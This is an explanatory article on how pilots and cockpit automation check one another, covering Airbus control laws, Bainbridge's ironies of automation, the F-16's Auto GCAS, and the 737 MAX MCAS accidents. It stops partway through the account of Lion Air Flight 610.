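# Sharing control between a human pilot and an AI co-pilot: error prevention, takeover after failure, and the risks of hacking and lost connections

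## How pilots and automation share the work of flying

Two pilots and a set of computers share the work of flying a modern airliner. The pilots choose the route, talk to air traffic control and usually steer by hand only around takeoff and landing. For most of the flight in between, an autopilot holds the aircraft on the path they have set. Other automated systems sound an alarm when the aircraft gets too slow or too close to the ground, or move the controls without waiting for the pilot.

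The Sperry Corporation built the first gyroscopic autopilot in 1912. Two years later, Lawrence Sperry demonstrated it to a crowd in Paris by flying with both hands off the controls. It kept the aircraft straight and level, which somewhat reduced the pilot's fatigue. Later systems can also block pilot commands that would stall the aircraft.

An assistant is any onboard automation that watches, advises or acts alongside the pilot. Most assistants in airline service run conventional software, which follows rules engineers wrote in advance. An AI co-pilot is an assistant that uses machine learning for tasks a second pilot would do, and it is still mainly at the research stage. With either kind, safety depends on the pilot and the assistant checking each other. The assistant may stop a pilot's dangerous mistake, and the pilot may have to stop an assistant that has failed or is working from false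 data, possibly supplied by an attacker.

### The two-pilot cockpit

Airline pilots already have a procedure for checking one another. At any moment, one is the pilot flying, who controls the flight path, and the other is the pilot monitoring, who checks it and handles supporting tasks. *AC 120-71B* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airlines, recommends that the pilot flying stay engaged even when the autopilot is steering, and hand over the role before starting any distracting task. To hand it over, one pilot assigns the role aloud, the other accepts it aloud, and they review the aircraft's state.

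Cross-checking also follows a script. If the aircraft drifts above the descent path to the runway, the pilot monitoring calls out the deviation and expects to hear "correcting", then to see the correction. If the other pilot doesn't respond to two calls in a row, an airline's procedures may have the pilot monitoring announce "I have control, going around", take the controls and climb away. The pilot monitoring doesn't first have to find out whether the other pilot is distracted or incapacitated, meaning partly or completely unable to fly.

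The second role used to be called "pilot not flying". In 2003 the FAA began to stress "pilot monitoring" instead, because a title should describe what a pilot does. US accident investigators have a long list of events in which poor monitoring played a part, including Air France Flight 447, whose crew lost control after the autopilot disconnected. People are bad at watching for things that rarely happen, and pilots often don't notice when their attention has slipped. Lapses happen in quiet periods as well as busy ones.

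A second human pilot also does work that no procedure lists. *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports arguments from speakers at a 2025 Royal Aeronautical Society conference. They said that conversation holds off boredom, that one pilot can ask the other about an odd noise, and that each can see when the other looks ill or has frozen in surprise. Some people quoted in the article oppose single-pilot airliners, and the speakers' points rest more on experience than on measurement. Still, these points describe much of what an AI co-pilot would have to replace.

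### Autopilots, warnings and protections

The pilot selects an altitude, a heading or a stored route, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces (the hinged panels on the wings and tail) to reach and hold it. If the pilot enters the wrong altitude, the autopilot will fly to the wrong altitude accurately. The autopilot also has modes, such as climbing at a set speed or climbing at a set vertical rate, and it can change modes without a direct command. Autopilots therefore reduce the pilot's work but add a new kind of mistake. A working group of US regulators and industry, reporting to the FAA in 2013, found mode-selection errors in 27% of the accidents it reviewed.

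A warning system compares the aircraft's state with a limit and alerts the crew when the aircraft gets close to it, but the crew still has to do the flying. Airliners carry warnings for terrain, for other aircraft on a collision course, and for an attempt to take off with the flaps in the wrong position.

Envelope protection is flight-control software that keeps the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, attitudes and loads in which it stays controllable and structurally intact. The best-known boundary of the envelope is the stall, in which a wing loses much of its lift because its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep.

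These systems differ in how much they leave to the pilot. Some only advise, and nothing changes until the pilot acts, so a false alarm distracts the pilot and, if repeated often enough, reduces trust. More independent assistants announce what they are about to do, then do it unless the pilot vetoes it in time. Failing to veto counts as agreement, even if the pilot is unconscious or too slow to respond. Other assistants act at once, and the pilot may first learn of the action by feeling the aircraft move. European regulators grade cockpit AI on a similar scale, based on how much of the decision the machine makes.

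Real aircraft combine different degrees of automation. In *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (2006), Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris describe three successive levels of safety: displays that keep the crew aware, warnings, and protections. For example, when an Airbus flies too slowly near the ground, a warning first calls out "Speed, speed, speed" to tell the pilot to add power. If the pilot does not add enough, a protection automatically sets the engines to full thrust.

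A system's authority is how far, how fast and how often it may move the controls. An assistant with more authority can stop errors that a warning would come too late to prevent, but its own faults are also more dangerous. One such fault is a nuisance activation, an intervention or warning when there is no real danger. The pilot can counter these faults with an override, an action by which one party cancels or overpowers the other's control. However, the pilot can also override an intervention that was right.

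### Fly-by-wire and the meaning of "manual"

In older aircraft, cables, pulleys and hydraulic valves connect the pilot's controls to the control surfaces. Fly-by-wire replaces that linkage with electrical signals that pass through computers. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, brought digital fly-by-wire to a family of airliners. The pilot moves a small sidestick, and the computers combine its position with airspeed, attitude and other measurements to work out how far each surface should move. A control law is the set of rules for that calculation.

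In normal law, the mode used in everyday flight, pulling the stick back commands a load factor, the multiple of normal weight that people on board feel, rather than a particular movement of the tail surfaces. With the stick centred, the computers hold 1 g, and the aircraft stays in level flight even as its speed changes. The protections are part of the same calculation. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in an aviation-safety reference work, gives the figures for the A330. Holding the stick fully to one side banks the aircraft to at most 67°, and when the pilot releases it, the aircraft rolls back to 33°. The nose can rise no more than 30° above the horizon and drop no more than 15° below it. Holding the stick fully back brings the wing to a maximum angle of attack short of the stall and keeps it there. A pilot avoiding another aircraft can therefore pull as hard as possible and concentrate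 on where to go.

All this depends on sensors and computers, and as they fail, the aircraft switches to simpler control laws. The A330 does this in the following steps.

| Control law | What the pilot's controls do | Protections that remain | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Stick commands load factor; computers trim the aircraft | All | Ordinary operation |
| Alternate 1 | Roll as in normal law; simpler pitch law | Load-factor and bank limits; no automatic stall protection | Fault in one air-data unit or one elevator |
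| Alternate 2 | Stick moves the roll surfaces directly | Load-factor limit; in some cases high-speed and angle-of-attack protection | Both engines out; faults in two air-data or two inertial units |
| Direct | Stick moves pitch and roll surfaces directly; pilot trims by hand | None | Failure of all three inertial units or all three primary computers |
| Mechanical backup | Trim wheel controls pitch; pedals move the rudder | None | Temporary loss of all electrical power |

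Airbus (2023) states that the protections of normal law survive any single system failure, but SKYbrary lists single faults that trigger alternate law, the first step down from normal law. This small disagreement may come from differences in the aircraft model or in what counts as a system.

"Manual control" can therefore mean two rather different jobs. In normal law, a pilot flying by hand tells the computers what the aircraft should do, and they carry it out within limits. In direct law, the pilot's inputs move the control surfaces directly, and nothing prevents the pilot from stalling the aircraft. A pilot who takes over after a failure will often get the less familiar job. The autopilot never works in direct law and may be unavailable in alternate law. Bad airspeed data may well have caused the failure, in which case the instruments are doubtful too. According to Airbus (2023), pilots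 in alternate law must keep the aircraft's limits in mind themselves, although since 2020 the company has made more alerts and protections available in that law.

Boeing took another approach with its 777. Near a limit, the controls get heavier and the pilot receives warnings, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can still exceed it. This helps when the protection is wrong, but it also lets a mistaken pilot put the aircraft in danger. Airbus reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners, which have envelope protection. The figure comes from a manufacturer, and newer aircraft differ from older ones in many other ways, so envelope protection accounts for only part of the reduction.

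### Each side as the other's backup

Error interception means detecting a dangerous human action or omission and correcting it before it causes harm. Envelope protection intercepts the pilot's errors in this way. The pilot is in turn expected to catch the assistant's failures through a takeover, in which one party takes control from the other.

Two flights show what pilots and automation can each contribute. In January 2009, a US Airways A320 lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of birds. The captain chose to ditch in the Hudson River, and investigators concluded that this gave the best chance of a survivable accident. They also found that the aircraft's automatic angle-of-attack protection had helped. In 2010, an engine exploded on a Qantas A380 carrying 469 people, and the debris cut hundreds of network cables. The crew received many advisories that made no sense or were plainly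 dangerous, including one to pump fuel from sound tanks into damaged ones. They disregarded these advisories and landed safely.

Accident statistics seldom include saves like the second one, because a malfunction that a crew handles well usually leaves no accident report. To include such cases, the FAA working group used data from trained observers who had sat in on 9,155 ordinary flights. Crews had to deal with malfunctions on 20% of those flights. Malfunctions were also a factor in more than half of the 20 major incidents that the group studied, but in only 15% of the 26 accidents, which suggests that crews contain most of them. The same accidents support the case for assistants, because investigators had identified manual handling errors in over 60% of them, and pilots had trusted the automation too much in about a quarter. The sample is small and ends in 2009, so it is weak evidence of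 present rates.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic objection to using people as a backup in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mostly about industrial plants but includes some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, yet they leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate, an arbitrary collection that includes the hardest ones. The operator must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

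Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. Bainbridge observed that a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now be inexperienced, overcorrecting and unable to tell whether the machine or the last control movement is at fault. Takeovers also happen when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs to be more skilled than average despite a lack of recent practice.

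Another difficulty is knowing the current situation. Operators in manually run plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must act within seconds of an alarm cannot prepare this way and has to decide with minimal information.

Close monitoring cannot make up for this either. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. The best automation may also require the most spending on training, because people seldom need to intervene.

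It is plausible that relying on automation weakens pilots' manual flying skills, and some evidence supports this, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) notes that pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of their flight time, and it treats the decline of manual skill as a safety weakness. The 2013 working group cited a 1995 study that found measurable differences in control inputs between pilots of more and less automated aircraft, particularly in abnormal situations. Almost every organisation the group interviewed mentioned a possible decline, but few could give direct evidence because airlines did not usually collect data on hand-flying skill.

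Bainbridge did not conclude that people should work without computer help. One simulator study in the paper found that people did better by hand when they had a single simple task, but better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit. Another found that computer help made performance worse, because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

### A simple error model

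A short formula brings the two directions together:

*remaining dangerous events = human errors × (1 − share the assistant catches) + assistant faults × (1 − share the human catches) + common-cause failures*

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that pilots make 100 dangerous errors over some period and the assistant catches 95% of them, which leaves 5. The assistant has 10 dangerous faults and the pilots catch 80% of them, which leaves 2. There are also 3 common-cause failures, in which one fault or attack disables or misleads both a system and its backup. This brings the total to 10 dangerous events.

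To illustrate Bainbridge's argument, now suppose the pilots come to rely on the assistant, lose practice and pay less attention, so they catch only half of its faults. Five faults get through instead of two, and the total rises to 13, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

A designer might accept the loss because raising the assistant's catch rate from 95% to 98% would bring the total back to 10. But this assumes that the assistant still has only 10 faults. If a flawed software update or an attack raised that number to 40, vigilant pilots would miss 8 and complacent ones would miss 20.

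Each Airbus flight control computer has two channels, one that commands and one that monitors, and the computer cuts its own output when the two diverge. This gives little protection against a cause that affects several computers at once. Traverse and colleagues report an A320 flight on which an air-conditioning failure overheated the electronics and disabled both of the main elevator and aileron computers, because one batch contained a component with the wrong temperature range. On an A340 flight, a peculiar fault in a single component temporarily disabled the logic of all three primary computers. Airbus also installs a second, simpler type of computer with different hardware and software, and its engineers believe these two flights justify that choice.

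Although a human backup works very differently from a flight computer, the two often depend on the same sensors, so a false airspeed reading or a forged satellite position can mislead both at once.

The formula treats the catch rates as fixed, but in practice they vary with the kind of fault and the phase of flight. It also has no separate term for mistakes that the assistant provokes, such as mode errors, or for pilots who override a correct intervention. It is still useful for showing which quantities a safety claim must include, since a figure for the errors an assistant prevents covers only the first term.

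### The time condition

A human can catch a fault only if there is time:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time available*

In a hypothetical case, a pilot needs 3 seconds to notice a fault, 6 to understand it and 3 to correct it, or 12 seconds in total. With the same skill and alertness, the pilot can deal with a failure that leaves 30 seconds to respond but not one that leaves 10.

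Bainbridge argued that the right response to a failure depends on how much time the operator has. An operator who has several minutes to work out what is happening can respond manually. If a failure does its damage within a few seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. For failures between these extremes, people can gain time with responses so well practised that they need little thought, which takes frequent training in a realistic simulator. Shutting down is often the safe choice in an industrial plant, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying while somebody finds the fault.

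The Airbus H160 helicopter alerts its pilot five to seven seconds before it enters a vortex ring state, in which the main rotor loses lift. An alert alone is enough if the pilot recognises it and already knows the response, but diagnosing it first could take the whole interval. An assistant that acts unless the pilot vetoes it faces the same limit, because waiting for a veto uses up some of that time.

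Pilots can also be slow to notice a wrong entry in an automatic system, because it may have no visible effect until much later. When flying by hand, they often correct their own slips within seconds because they see how the aircraft responds.

How well a pilot understands the situation after taking control depends heavily on the handover, which includes both the transfer of control and the information that goes with it. Two pilots exchanging roles first review the state of the aircraft. When an autopilot disconnects, the pilot gets an alarm and some messages and has to work out the rest while flying.

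## Auto GCAS: a system that recovers a fighter before it hits the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is software that takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, pulls it out of the dive and returns control to the pilot. It covers cases where the pilot can't meet the time condition because too few seconds remain or the pilot is unconscious. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed it over about three decades. It has been in service on the F-16 since 2014 and on the F-35 since 2019.

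Auto GCAS is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in aiming at a target, or unconscious because a hard turn has drained blood from the brain. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The US Air Force had 34 of them in F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, according to *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012).

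Engineers tried warnings first. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at AFRL, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six warning systems and that its accident rate per flight hour had not changed. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and many of the warnings came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

### How the recovery works

Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, the software uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on the map. It scans the ground ahead and reduces it to a profile of the highest points. It also keeps recalculating the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. As long as that path clears the profile by a set buffer, the pilot can fly without interference, even in a steep dive. When the path touches the buffer, the software commands the recovery.

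Just before Auto GCAS acts, chevrons converge on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot, and a warning sounds. The system then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. It holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

The F-16 version always uses this one manoeuvre. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance, and that it leaves the onboard computer less to calculate. Pilots also trust it more readily because it matches their training.

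The pilot can end the recovery at any time, or switch the whole system off. A "norm" setting gives full safety buffers, while a "min" setting shrinks them for very low flying, at the price of less protection. A pilot who feels disoriented can also start an automatic recovery by hand. During a recovery, a conscious pilot can pull harder than the software does. The first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g and levelled off at 1,680 feet, which Air Force Magazine puts at roughly 1,300 feet higher than the automatic pull-up alone would have managed. (Elsewhere the same article gives the height of that recovery as just over 500 feet.)

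The handover at the end is fairly easy, because the pilot gets back an upright aircraft that is moving away from the ground. But Auto GCAS doesn't navigate or land, so a pilot who has passed out still has to wake up to do both.

### A simplified pull-up

A worked example shows how late a recovery can start. Suppose a fighter is diving at 30° at a speed of 200 m/s and pulls 5 g. Gravity cancels about 1 g of this, which leaves a net 4 g to bend the flight path upward. The aircraft follows an arc with this radius:

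*radius = speed² ÷ net acceleration = 200² ÷ (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,020 m*

Levelling off along that arc costs some height:

*height lost in the turn = radius × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 137 m*

Allow one second for the aircraft to roll upright and for the g to build up. The aircraft is descending at 200 × sin 30° = 100 m/s, so the delay costs another 100 m. The recovery must therefore begin at least 237 m above the ground, which is about 2.4 seconds before impact on the original path. Steeper or faster dives need more room:

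| Dive angle and speed | Lost in the turn | Lost in the delay | Total height needed | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30°, 200 m/s | 137 m | 100 m | 237 m | 2.4 s |
| 30°, 300 m/s | 307 m | 150 m | 457 m | 3.0 s |
| 60°, 200 m/s | 510 m | 173 m | 683 m | 3.9 s |

The calculation assumes flat ground, constant speed, a circular arc and full g after one second. It leaves out safety buffers and treats the pull of gravity across the flight path as a constant 1 g, although this pull varies a little with the dive angle.

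Even so, it shows why a fixed trigger height works badly. At 200 m/s, a 240 m trigger would be just high enough for a 30° dive but far too low for a 60° dive. Raising it to 690 m would cover both, but would interrupt the shallower dive 4.5 seconds earlier than necessary. Burns's team therefore based Auto GCAS on time to impact instead of altitude. For simplicity, the F-22's system keeps the recovery manoeuvres but triggers them at a preset altitude.

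### Why preventing collisions comes last

Auto GCAS has three requirements, in order of priority. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, gives the official wording, which amounts to this:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and hold close formation without interruption.
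3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

The order looks upside down for a collision-avoidance system, but Hobbs and colleagues report that it proved critical to getting the system accepted.

"Do no harm" mostly means not intervening at the wrong time. Auto GCAS doesn't act during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, or when its angle of attack is already very high. It also doesn't act if a subsystem it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed inertial navigation unit, which must not cause the software to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Automatic checks look for missing signals and for values outside a reasonable range. Faults of this kind made MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, so dangerous. A false satellite position that looks plausible could be harder for such checks to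 catch.

The case for putting "do not interfere" above the recovery itself rests on the off switch. One pilot told researchers during development that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The protection a fleet really gets is therefore a product:

*protection = share of flying time with the system on × share of collisions it prevents when on*

In a hypothetical example, a system that prevents 98% of collisions when it is on, but that pilots switch off for 30% of their flying, prevents about 69% overall. A system that intervenes less readily and prevents only 90% protects pilots better if it always stays on. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, likewise rank preventing needless interventions above recovering the aircraft. A needless pull-up could also send a fighter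 into another aircraft flying close by.

With Auto GCAS, the term "nuisance activation" also covers acting too soon. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) includes premature interventions because they disrupt what the pilot is doing and damage trust, even if the ground is close.

In 1995, researchers tested what counts as too soon for an automatic recovery. They had pilots fly towards the ground at many combinations of speed, dive angle and bank, and start an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The researchers then measured how much time was left before a recovery would only just scrape the ground. They treated any automatic recovery that began with less than 1.5 seconds left as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. According to Burns, the final design acts with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left.

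In the 30° example, a recovery that just scrapes the ground begins 2.4 seconds before impact. Auto GCAS would act between 3.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact. A pilot at the comfort limit would pull up at 3.9 seconds, so an attentive pilot would never notice the system. But if the system acts at 2.6 seconds, the margin is only 25 m of height, and an error in the map, the position or the predicted pull-up could use it up.

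Any protective system that can take control faces this trade-off. The earlier it acts, the larger the errors it can tolerate in its own data, but the more often it interrupts safe flying. Better maps and predictions let the system wait longer for the same level of safety. A gentler intervention can also help. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes newer filters, based on control barrier functions, on a modified F-16. Such filters gradually adjust the pilot's command as the aircraft nears a limit, instead of switching to a fixed manoeuvre, but they are more complex and usually need more computing power.

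### Flight tests and the rescue of May 2016

AFRL and its partners tested the system on a modified F-16 in a programme that ended in 2010. Fabara reports more than 2,000 automatic recoveries, while Shapiro reports 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups with no failures. The larger figure may include recoveries that pilots started manually, since the programme also tested those.

If the 1,670 pull-ups count as independent trials, an unbroken run of successes means, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 560. This is good evidence that the manoeuvre works when the system triggers, but weaker evidence about emergencies in service, because the test team chose the dives and knew what to expect.

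The best-documented emergency took place over Arizona on 5 May 2016. A foreign student pilot, call sign Ocho, began a turn of more than 8 g at about 17,000 feet and fainted. Pilots usually notice their vision narrowing first, but in Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Ocho reports no such warning this time. With its afterburner on, the F-16 dropped into a steep dive.

*In the Seat With AGCAS* (Jaros, 2016) reports the altitudes and speeds. The instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, was watching from another aircraft and radioed an order to recover as the student passed 12,320 feet at 587 knots. He repeated it at 10,800 feet, with the F-16 in a 55° dive at 613 knots. He called a third time less than two seconds later, and at about that moment Auto GCAS began the recovery, at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The cockpit's voice warning had already called out "altitude, altitude"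 with no effect.

Ocho regained consciousness to the instructor's voice, was confused for about a second, then saw the ground and pulled back on the stick. The aircraft was already recovering by then. It levelled off below 4,400 feet, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The simplified formula gives a height loss of about 4,900 feet for a 55° dive at that speed, close to the actual loss of roughly 4,400 feet. On the same assumptions, the aircraft would have lost about 900 feet during one second of confusion.

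The instructor saw the danger in time but could not reach the controls. The student, who had the controls, was unconscious and then confused while the aircraft lost most of its remaining height.

### How many pilots and aircraft it has saved

The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary has credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page gives the same totals. The government figure, from the Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Most of these saves had happened by July 2020, the date of the latest save in an earlier laboratory count of 11 pilots and 10 aircraft.

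In 2012 the Air Force expected the system to save 10 pilots and 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16. It has already saved more than 10 pilots and nearly 14 aircraft.

All 12 aircraft in Lockheed's count are F-16s. The F-35 was originally due to get Auto GCAS around 2026, but the company brought the date forward by seven years (Lockheed Martin, 2019). The F-35 programme office forecasts that the system will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's service life.

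These counts come from the organisations that built the system, and identifying a save means judging what would have happened without it. In at least two cases, the first save and the one in May 2016, the pilot was also pulling up. The system acts so late that most of the aircraft would very likely have crashed without it. A before-and-after comparison of crashes per flight hour would be stronger evidence, because it would also count the crashes the system missed.

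### Crashes it did not prevent

AFRL estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions. An AFRL specialist said it "essentially solved" the problem for the F-16 models that received it first. Many fatal crashes happened in aircraft that did not have it. In November 2014, as the Air Force was starting to install the system, Matthew LaCourse became disoriented during a practice intercept and crashed into the Gulf of Mexico. Captain William Dubois died less than a month later after becoming disoriented on a landing approach in the Middle East.

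Soon afterwards, Auto GCAS saved a pilot who had known both men. The pilot wrote that installing the system earlier might have prevented both crashes. This is plausible for LaCourse but less certain for Dubois, because the system doesn't activate during landings, when pilots fly towards the ground intentionally.

Older F-16s took longer to equip because their flight-control computers were analogue and had no software to change. Engineers had to add digital processor cards before they could install Auto GCAS, and Lockheed expected those aircraft to start receiving it in 2020. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 system in April 2026, according to *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Teichmann, 2026).

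Auto GCAS also does not prevent midair collisions, which cause about 24% of F-16 losses. Two F-16s collided over Kansas during a training exercise in October 2014, and another hit a civilian Cessna, killing both people in the Cessna. AFRL built a combined system to prevent both ground and midair collisions and flight-tested it successfully in 2017. However, each aircraft has to know where the others are, and AFRL later reported that it still lacked a data link fast and secure enough for everyday use.

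### Why pilots accepted it

The Air Force had a working version in the early 1990s but halted the programme. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the decision in 2003 and saw that the study behind it listed accidents without the hours flown, so it couldn't be used to calculate accident rates. He added the hours and found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because the pilot reacted too slowly or was incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. Some pilots whom Jaros interviewed also blamed the halt on leaders who preferred to spend the money on weapons and other upgrades.

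Many of the pilots' early complaints concerned strafing, in which the pilot dives at a ground target to fire the gun. One pilot from a test squadron told Jaros that the system interrupts a strafing run only if the aircraft is too slow and shallow, or very fast and steep. That squadron had three nuisance pull-ups in 1,000 flying hours. At that rate, a pilot with a 2,000-hour career would have about six, and would most likely never need a real one. Pilots would keep the system on only if they found those interruptions tolerable.

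Pilots apparently trust the system. Jaros had not met a current or former F-16 pilot who disliked it, although his sample was informal and some of the pilots had lost friends in crashes the system might have prevented. Hobbs and colleagues attribute test pilots' trust to the off switch, the familiar manoeuvre and the system's known reliability of 98%.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. It is a form of run time assurance, in which a simple monitor that engineers can inspect supervises a more complex controller and intervenes when a limit is near. In Auto GCAS, the complex controller is the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues argue that the same arrangement could supervise a neural network, because the monitor checks what the aircraft is about to do, regardless of how the command was produced.

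Avoiding the ground is unusually well suited to automation. The ground doesn't move, and the aircraft carries a map of it. Pilots don't want to reach the ground except when landing, so the software doesn't have to infer their intentions. A fighter is also powerful and strong enough that rolling upright and pulling up is nearly always the right response, and the intervention takes only seconds.

A heavily loaded C-130 transport may not be able to climb over a mountain ahead, so it might have to turn away, and the software would have to choose a direction. In a mid-air conflict, the AFRL system selects from nine manoeuvres, and the two aircraft have to coordinate a compatible pair while both are moving.

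## The Boeing 737 MAX and Qantas Flight 72: protective systems acting on false data

Auto GCAS does not intervene when a system it depends on has failed, but the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX did. This software pushed the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high, and it took that angle from a single sensor. False readings from the sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. MCAS was conventional automation and did not use machine learning.

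### What MCAS was for

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US accident investigators, explains that the engines and their new housings tended to push the nose further up when the angle of attack was already high. The control column should feel heavier as a pilot approaches a stall, but this upward push worked against that. Boeing added MCAS to correct the problem, at first for fairly high speeds and later for low speeds too.

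MCAS changed the angle of the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also adjust this angle to trim the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without a constant push or pull on the control column. The column moves the elevators, panels hinged to the back of the stabilizer. Pilots normally trim with switches on the control wheel that run an electric motor, but they can also turn a trim wheel by hand. The cockpit trim scale runs from 0 units, fully nose-down, to about 17, and each unit is one degree of stabilizer angle.

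KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account of the Lion Air crash, explains that MCAS could act only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on speed. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on either side of the nose that line up with the airflow, and two flight control computers, each connected to the vane on its own side. Only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight, so a correct reading from the other vane had no effect on MCAS.

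On other 737s, pulling the column back stops the stabilizer from trimming nose-down. MCAS was meant to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing had to disable this safeguard whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back, which any pilot would do on feeling the nose drop, then no longer stopped the trim motor.

### One activation cycle

The flight recorder of Lion Air 610 shows how a false reading kept MCAS going. The left vane read about 21° too high throughout the flight. One cycle went like this:

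1. At 23:25:40 UTC, MCAS began trimming nose-down. In six seconds it moved the stabilizer from 6.19 units to 4.67.
2. The captain pressed the trim switches, which stopped MCAS immediately. About eight seconds of nose-up trim brought the stabilizer back to 6.27 units.
3. Using the switches also reset MCAS, after a delay of five seconds.
4. The vane still read too high, so at 23:26:00 MCAS started again.

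Boeing had assumed that pilots would trim all the way back to neutral each time. If they trimmed back less than MCAS had taken, the difference carried over:

*new stabilizer position = old position − MCAS movement + pilot's nose-up trim*

The largest stabilizer movement in the two accidents was 2.5 units in nine seconds. It started at 4.6 units, so a second movement of the same size would have taken the stabilizer to its nose-down stop. A short press on the trim switches could therefore be worse than none, because it reversed little of the movement and allowed MCAS to start again.

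### The Lion Air crew that recovered

A different crew had flown the same aircraft the evening before, from Denpasar to Jakarta, with the same fault. Engineers in Denpasar had just replaced the left vane because of earlier speed and altitude faults. The replacement had a 21° error, which the installation test missed.

As Flight 043 lifted off, a motor called the stick shaker began rattling the captain's control column to warn of a stall, and it continued for about 96 minutes, until landing. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings also disagreed with the first officer's, because the computers use the angle of attack to calculate them. The captain kept the nose at 15° and the engines at takeoff thrust, decided that the left-hand display was wrong, and gave control to the first officer.

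A third pilot, also qualified on the MAX and travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, warned that the aircraft was diving. The first officer found the column too heavy to hold. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain diagnosed a runaway stabilizer, a fault pilots train for. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor, more than two minutes after making an urgency call about failed instruments. A few minutes later the captain switched the motor back on, and the nose-down trim returned almost at once. The crew switched the motor off again and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

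They then carried on to Jakarta with the stick shaker running, which KNKT calls highly unusual. Of 30 flights with stick-shaker activations that Boeing recorded between 2001 and 2018, only five continued to their destination.

The captain's entry in the maintenance log covered the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the control-feel system, but left out the stick shaker and the runaway stabilizer. The crew had also put the cutout switches back to normal. The Indonesian report's contributing factors, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, include the incomplete entry because it left the engineers in Jakarta and the next crew without information they needed.

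A cockpit message, "AOA DISAGREE", should have alerted the pilots to the problem with the vane. By mistake, the MAX's display software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About 20% of airlines had chosen the indicator, but Lion Air had not. Boeing found the mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020.

### Lion Air 610

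The next crew took off from Jakarta at about 6:20 the following morning. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway, followed by a false takeoff-configuration warning and the airspeed and altitude disagreements. The captain was flying, and the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed.

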